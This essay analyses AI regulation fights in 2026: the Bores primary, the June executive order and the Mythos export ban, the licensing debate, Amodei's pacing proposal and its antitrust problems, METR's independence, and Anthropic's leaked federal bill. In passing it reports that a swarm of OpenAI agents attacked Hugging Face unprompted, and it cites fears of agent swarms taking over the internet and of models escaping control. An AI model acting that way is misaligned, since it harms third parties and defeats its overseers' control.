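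The two camps opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Alex Bores, who had introduced the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. That was more than a third of the $22 million that groups on its side had spent on the 2026 elections by late June. Safety groups had spent nearly $28 million, according to figures from the newsletter Transformer in Fortune (2026).

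Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who led him by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The money may have decided such a close race, but Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, and the attacks had made Bores nationally known. Because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, Leading the Future succeeded if it wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, but not if it wanted to keep out supporters of AI laws like his.

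The $8 million spent on one primary is strong evidence of what the donors wanted, especially since the Associated Press reported in Newsday that Bores's AI legislation had angered the industry. It is weaker evidence of their motive, because a donor who sincerely thinks a law will do harm has the same reason to pay for advertisements as one who is protecting profits. Federal lobbying reports are weaker evidence still, since companies must list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

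The effect on policy is harder to measure than the effect on an election. Bores said powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". If that worked, other legislators would decide not to introduce bills, and those decisions leave no record. A researcher could look for the effect by comparing how legislators in competitive and safe seats changed their behavior after the race. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of the Chamber of Progress, thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. Fortune found that AI companies had so far got very little in return across 35 elections.

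Gaining access to congressional staff can cost the industry less than funding election campaigns. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that about a dozen congressional aides travelled to Austin at the industry's expense. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that wanted preemption. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. A trip like this could give aides the industry's view of the problem before they hear anyone else's. To show that the trip changed a bill, an accuser would need to find a request from the meetings that later appeared in the bill's text.

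### The June order and two interrupted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The White House then drafted an order that would give the government early access to such models. It invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May but cancelled hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and from other technology leaders reportedly stopped the signing. Publicly, they worried about losing ground to China, but there was also concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

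Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The commerce secretary also gained a consulting role.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section setting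 out this process authorises a mandatory licence.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had launched three days earlier. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces the directive partly to a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit.

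The models were offline for 18 days. The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) reports that Anthropic got them back online after it agreed to work with the government on safety protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions "should circumstances change".

The department's legal authority was doubtful. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, but they are a strained fit here, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The answers a model might give don't exist yet, and the department's own position is that potential access isn't a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights,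 but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company said it didn't believe such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

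### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written in August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but sees the withdrawal of Anthropic's models as the threat behind each later request. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, for Lawfare, that two months later outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who could read it.

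Conner's organisation is a frequent opponent of Trump, but some on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the arrangement in June as an involuntary system of preapproval. But Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a president can't create a mandatory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one who tried.

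That is true of the law, but a court can act only if someone sues. A company that expects approval within weeks may lose more from a lawsuit than from waiting, and may not want to anger officials who will review its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to cooperate. I wouldn't call the framework a full licensing system before seeing what happens when a company refuses, though the practical effect on these two in June was much the same.

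The licence that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 had protections that this system lacks.

| | Altman's 2023 proposal | The system of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new act of Congress | An executive order, with export controls as a threat |
| Models covered | Those above a level of capability or computation | Those that the NSA selects with classified tests |
| Before release | Safety tests that a model must pass | Up to 30 days of government access |
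| Outside check | Independent audits | Unknown, since the framework is secret |
| After release | The agency can revoke a licence | The Commerce Department can restore export controls |

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. In March, before these events, the economist Tyler Cowen had defended informal control in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation*. He argued that AI companies already kept security officials informed and behaved carefully for fear of formal rules. He thought this arrangement had worked fairly well because it could adapt faster than Congress, but he didn't expect it to last.

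### The accusation after June

Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. The administration then created an approval system, despite having promised not to, and Anthropic was the first company that system hurt. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for it, and officials who are worried about safety can create a licensing requirement without an incumbent's help. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post opposing the June order, interpreted it as a victory for safety-minded officials over Sacks's faction.

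An accuser could fairly reply that Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos set off the order. But the announcement would have been a remarkably bad strategy for gaining an advantage, since it gave control of the company's best product to an administration it was already fighting. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Anthropic might have wanted a licensing system and misjudged who would run it. The June events can't rule that out, but they make the simple version of the charge less likely.

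Transformer suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic and was not seriously alarmed by the model. The feud makes this plausible. But OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon deal, also had to wait, which suggests officials had some concern about the models themselves. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The lobbying that visibly changed the June order came from opponents of licensing. After their calls, the maximum period of government access fell by two-thirds, to 30 days. Whether this was corrosive capture depends on how long officials need to test a model for dangerous hacking abilities. If 30 days is enough, the change removed a pointless delay. Sacks's intervention was consistent with his objection to a "permissioning regime" in March. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that executives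 who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their willingness to criticise an ally is some evidence that their objections to licensing were sincere.

The system could still protect large companies, even though they didn't design it. Anthropic could survive 18 days without its best models because it had others to sell, but a start-up with one product might not. A classified threshold also favours companies that already deal with security officials. Newcomers would benefit most from the proposal in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* to keep the tests secret but publish a rough measure of computation or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

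For now, much of the pressure comes from the government and falls on the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Such favouritism would be an abuse of power, and it would also be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense if the favoured company had sought it.

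That could happen gradually. The railroads fought the Interstate Commerce Commission for decades before the two came to depend on each other. Anthropic now describes its arrangement with the government as a possible "template for effective global coordination". Under the June order, developers help choose the trusted partners who get a new model early. A company could use that role to keep the model from a competitor's customers. While the framework stays secret, the competitor might never learn why.

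## The 2026 proposal that AI companies slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. Earlier proposals would have made companies disclose information, pass tests or wait for approval. His also required competitors to agree on how fast they would improve their products, which American antitrust law normally forbids. Critics who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture now also accused it of trying to form a cartel.

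The idea already had support inside the industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

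By "pacing" he didn't mean that companies should stop training models. They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
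2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He also wanted Congress to require transparency and outside audits, and wrote that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government could "mediate or at least enable these discussions", according to Erick Erickson's column in The Alpena News.

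Sam Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the plan and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on making models safer. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give them that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competitors won't stop racing unless they are offered something like this, which is also what a cartel offers its members.

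### Why competitors can't normally agree to slow down

Suppose two leading developers each release a new model every six months, spending $5 billion per model. Neither wins many customers from the other, because each improvement only matches the competitor's. Neither would slow down alone, since its customers would leave. If they agree to release one model a year, each saves $5 billion a year, while customers wait longer for better products. The savings are the same whether the executives are worried about catastrophe or costs, so a sincere safety agreement can have the effects of a cartel.

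Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a court might treat a joint pause as one.

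Even if the court did weigh benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

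The legal risk depends on the design. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute, but little reason to expect the others to follow. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, although one company's failed test could still hold back another's product. A formal pact is the riskiest design because the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that would make it work are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

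Governments have sometimes approved agreements like this. In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board let American, TWA and United cut flights together on several transcontinental routes, with immunity from antitrust law. That precedent supports Amodei's critics, because the three airlines saved money and passengers had fewer flights to choose from. The cases differ because extra flights posed no danger to the public comparable to that of AI.

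The US government had already signalled caution. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he didn't want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill in July with a narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats. That exemption would be much narrower than the one Amodei's second step needs, since warning a competitor about an attack doesn't limit anyone's output.

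On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements are rarely enough to prove an agreement. Altman's "we will do the same" is stronger evidence than most plaintiffs have, but he was promising to admit evaluators, not to delay products. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing stronger models that autumn. The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

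Most of the antitrust experts whose answers the US Chamber of Commerce published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead, who works on AI policy at the Center for Law & AI Risk, also recommends guidance and opposes a general exemption for AI companies. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that made developers stop when their models reached specified capabilities, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would remove the antitrust problem but make the question of capture more pressing, since it would also bind companies that had never agreed to slow down.

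### From a "DMV for AI" to a "cartel"

David Sacks, who had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture since 2025, repeated the charge in August on the *All-In* podcast. The investor Gavin Baker then said on the podcast that people he trusted had heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei predict that the company might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

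Amodei replied on X that Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Sacks answered that any AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints.

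Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains can comply more easily, but said the public is still better off with the rules. His comparison holds for the cost of compliance but less well for delay, because a restaurant that opens six months late can still sell the same food, whereas a model may be out of date by then. Sacks therefore had a reasonable objection to a licensing agency, though not to a disclosure law such as SB 53.

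Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, had made a more detailed case in July, in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complex compliance rules. The exemptions Amodei described would meet his objection about start-ups. But Miller was also worried about open models, and the exemptions wouldn't help an open-weight developer whose model is powerful enough to be covered. Amodei said he wanted rules that left room for open weights while addressing their particular risks, but whether such models could survive would depend on the details.

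After the September essay, Sacks shifted his criticism from a government agency to the companies' own plan. In a reply quoted in The Alpena News, he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He added that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His two positions are consistent, and together they mean that each company has to decide its pace alone, because neither the government nor an agreement among companies may set it. But Sacks then needs an answer to Amodei's point that a company that slows down alone loses its customers to one that doesn't.

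Amodei had openly asked for the government to take part in the talks, which a secret cartel would avoid. His openness doesn't rule out a cartel, because companies can also seek legal protection for one, as the airlines did in 1971. Hanley and Rao (2026), two writers at the Washington Monthly, were as suspicious as Sacks but wanted the talks to continue under better rules. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own way to structure AI safety talks.

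Other critics on the left wanted more government. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump "a fool" for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but argued that his proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf mainly objected that Amodei would let the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

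The two men are closer on that point than they sound, since Amodei also asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. They disagree more about who should write the rules. Noah and Karpf share Sacks's distrust of Anthropic, but they would be satisfied with a strict law written without the companies, which Sacks would strongly oppose.

### Checking Erickson's column

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, supported Sacks's charge with many claims about money and timing. Some are accurate, but others are wrong, and several prove less than he suggests.

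| Claim in the column | What a check finds |
|---|---|
| Altman made the same commitment on evaluators within a day | Correct |
| Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round | Wrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part |
| The people who own Anthropic also fund the safety movement | True of Tallinn and Moskovitz, but Amazon and Google have invested far more in Anthropic |
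| Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on AI safety advocacy | No source given, and his philanthropy also pays for research |
| Anthropic hired the evaluator | Anthropic chose METR, but METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations |
| Meta, with its open models, is the competitor most exposed | Doubtful, since the best open-weight models now come from China |
| Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year | Correct |
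| Anthropic has never had a profitable year | Correct, although it has had profitable quarters |

The mistake about the funding round barely weakens Erickson's argument, because Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and give money to AI safety groups. Their donations do show a shared interest. But both men were worried about AI before Anthropic existed, so they may have invested in the company because of that worry, rather than funding safety groups to help the company.

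Erickson also suggests that the publicity around Jacob Coxon was part of a campaign. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) confirms that Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned a few days before Amodei's essay and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Erickson writes that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post, and that Coxon once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. Even if both details are correct, they show only that Coxon spoke to a reporter before posting and had received money from a donor to many AI safety projects, not that Anthropic arranged for an employee to denounce it. It is also unsurprising that 76% of a sample of accounts that shared the post were foreign, because most X users live outside the United States.

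Erickson's best argument is that Amodei asked for audits, which a large company can easily afford, but left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm. In 2024, however, Anthropic had asked California to rely on holding companies liable for catastrophes instead of penalizing them before one happened, which makes the omission less revealing.

Erickson discloses at the end of the column that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote nearly all of it and concluded that the events looked like a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion is only as reliable as the facts it is based on, which Erickson was responsible for checking.

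### How independent is METR?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument doesn't depend on which organisation does the evaluating.

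The blogger SE Gyges made the most detailed case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

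The money is harder to trace. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but concedes there is no proof.

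METR replies that it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and discloses those it can't remove. It says it is funded by donations and acknowledges that companies have given it access to models. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR had never accepted payment from these companies for running evaluations. These rules remove the most obvious conflict, but they don't cover friendships or money that an investor gives through another organisation.

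Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its early talks with Hugging Face, which campaigned against SB 1047 on behalf of open-source developers, could add an evaluator with fewer personal ties to Anthropic's staff.

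The terms improved that month. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It could veto publication of a review that METR had agreed to do before the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and said that Anthropic had removed nothing and that they had changed no conclusions.

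In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. That is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions would also protect trade secrets, and readers can't judge which purpose mattered more.

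Karpf points out that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply for a job there, a problem that no conflict-of-interest policy will solve. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, whose fraud the accounting firm failed to expose. Unlike Andersen, METR does not collect large fees from the company it evaluates, but the prospect of a much better salary could also make an evaluator cautious.

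A law could give evaluators a right of access that companies can't withdraw, have someone other than the company choose the evaluators, and make evaluators wait before taking a job there. But legal authority isn't enough to prevent capture. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which places examiners inside large American banks, also issued some of the mortgage rulings that Carpenter and Moss use as an example of corrosive capture.

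Gyges thinks it is strange to call any of this regulatory capture, because METR was never a regulator. He is right for now. If Congress required evaluations and Anthropic's preferred evaluators got the work, an accuser could ask whether they went easy on Anthropic or were harder on its competitors.

### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). On the same day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to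 Regulate AI*, described little enthusiasm for his ideas outside Anthropic, but OpenAI shared the aim.

To set a shared limit, companies need a common way to measure their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Any company can calculate perplexity with little computation, and a limit based on it would be easy to write down.

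Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can improve at hacking or research this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so it could become more dangerous while staying below the limit.

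Kaplan works for a competitor that might do worse under OpenAI's measure, but outsiders can test his objections by comparing models' perplexity with their performance on real tasks. If the two often diverge, a perplexity limit would mostly restrain companies that rely on larger training runs and favour those that are better at reinforcement learning.

### Who would gain from a shared limit

The commercial effect depends on what the limit restricts. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a follower's scores 80, and each would normally gain 20 points a year.

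| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 120 |
| Both may gain at most 10 points a year | 120 | 100 |
| Only the leader is limited to 10 points a year | 120 | 120 |
| Neither may exceed 110 | 110 | 110 |

A leader that wanted to protect its position would choose the second rule, which keeps its lead and lets it spend less on staying ahead. Under the third and fourth rules, the follower catches up. Amodei's claim that he wants to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones fits the third rule, but his September proposal does not specify how the limits would work. Even under the third rule, the follower would face the same limit once it reached the frontier, so it could catch up with the leader but would struggle to overtake it.

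OpenAI's proposal resembles the fourth rule, except that a company can pass the limit by showing that its safeguards are good enough. The companies with the most safety staff would probably do this first. A follower whose model was just as good could have to wait at the limit because its paperwork was worse.

Open-weight developers could use a slowdown to catch up, but they might then get stuck at the same point. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so a developer may never be able to show that its safeguards are adequate. But the best open-weight developers are Chinese and outside any agreement between American companies, and they would gain the most from an American slowdown if they kept going. Amodei wants to negotiate with China but also to keep the export controls on chips, which would help protect the American lead.

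A voluntary agreement would be a poor way to keep competitors out, because those who refused to join could overtake the members. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that AI companies could act like the oil exporters' cartel, since their executives are so competitive and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to take part. To make a slowdown profitable for long, the members would need the government to impose it on everyone else. Kolko thought that American businesses had turned to the federal government for this reason after 1900, when their private arrangements kept failing. But a sincere safety agreement would also need the government to bind outsiders, because a reckless one could cause the catastrophe that the members had slowed down to avoid.

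The public would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, and might pay more for AI during the delay. In return it would get whatever safety the companies produced with the extra time. In the example of the two developers, each saved $5 billion a year by releasing fewer models. If they spent that money to make their models safer, customers would get something for the delay. If they kept it as profit, the agreement would have worked as a cartel, whatever its members intended. An embedded evaluator with access to the accounts could check how they used the money.

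## Anthropic's draft federal bill and its rivals in Congress

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. David Sacks had accused the company for much of the previous year of seeking rules that would keep out its competitors. Many critics of the draft, however, were AI safety advocates, who said it would make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in a policy framework the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the critics' best evidence is that the draft left out several of the framework's safeguards.

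### The June framework

Anthropic (2026) set out its Advanced AI Framework in June. Anthropic's accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. This proposal went well beyond SB 53, the California disclosure law that Anthropic had endorsed after legislators removed its provision for outside audits.

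The framework applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test covers well-funded companies that don't yet have much revenue.

Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator would see the unredacted report and could publish its disagreements.

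Anthropic warned in the framework about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluators. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones to developers at random. It also suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry.

The framework gave lawmakers several options for blocking models. An agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could let the agency act on its own or require it to go to court. In an emergency, a temporary restriction could take effect at once and lapse if a court didn't uphold it.

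The framework said Congress should override state laws only if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the toughest measures Anthropic was proposing, and then only on the specific subjects those rules covered.

### The dispute over mandatory audits

The call for mandatory audits revived the old argument about entry barriers, with critics saying a federal audit requirement would shield the largest companies from competition. The dispute didn't simply follow party lines. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on it, contributed a joint article to the debate that June.

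The framework's thresholds exempt most start-ups, which answers much of the charge that it would shield established companies from competition. The charge is stronger for a well-funded newcomer that crosses the spending threshold before it has much to sell. Such a company could afford the fee for an evaluation but might struggle to find an evaluator. The framework acknowledges that a mature market in independent evaluation doesn't exist, yet it would give developers only six months after the law passed to hire an evaluator. An established company that already works with one would have an advantage. If an agency could forbid releases until the evaluation was complete, a shortage of evaluators would have some of the effects of a licensing requirement.

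Ball had earlier warned, in a 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that the industry could capture a central AI regulator. He proposed that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. One company might find it harder to control several private bodies than a single agency, but because those bodies would compete for developers' business, the plan depends heavily on the government's oversight of them.

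In The New Republic, Timothy Noah complained about who would write the rules. The leaked bill is good evidence for that complaint, since Anthropic had drafted legislation itself. But advocacy groups also draft bills, and Anthropic says congressional offices asked to see its ideas as a bill. Kolko compared what industries requested with what Congress passed, and the leak will let researchers do the same for AI.

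### What the leaked draft would have done

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and disclose, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could act.

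The word "imminent" could have been a greater obstacle than the numbers. Suppose a model somewhat raised the chance that a biological attack would kill 1,000 people in the next five years. The possible death toll is 20 times the threshold, and the risk is foreseeable, but a judge might well find that it isn't imminent.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explained that the department would have needed its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said, and that the court would have decided "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't tell the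 court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Evaluators would register with the department and certify their own qualifications. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Anthropic had warned about this kind of evaluator shopping in June, but the draft had no licensing or standards to prevent it.

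An evaluator who found an imminent risk had to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment, so a slow assessment could delay the warning by weeks.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could have strengthened them. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can "evolve in time".

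### How it compared with the FRONTIER Act

Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill's duties would depend on a developer's size and include independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

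The act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June. LawAI called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte had supported the ten-year ban on state AI laws but now accepted substantial federal duties, while Trahan wanted more oversight but accepted broad preemption. LawAI thought a similar bill would be an excellent first step if it overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

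Anthropic's draft dropped the FRONTIER Act's standards for evaluators, and Hashim judged that it would make it much harder for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Both bills would have overridden SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but only Anthropic's was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that under Anthropic's draft, a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

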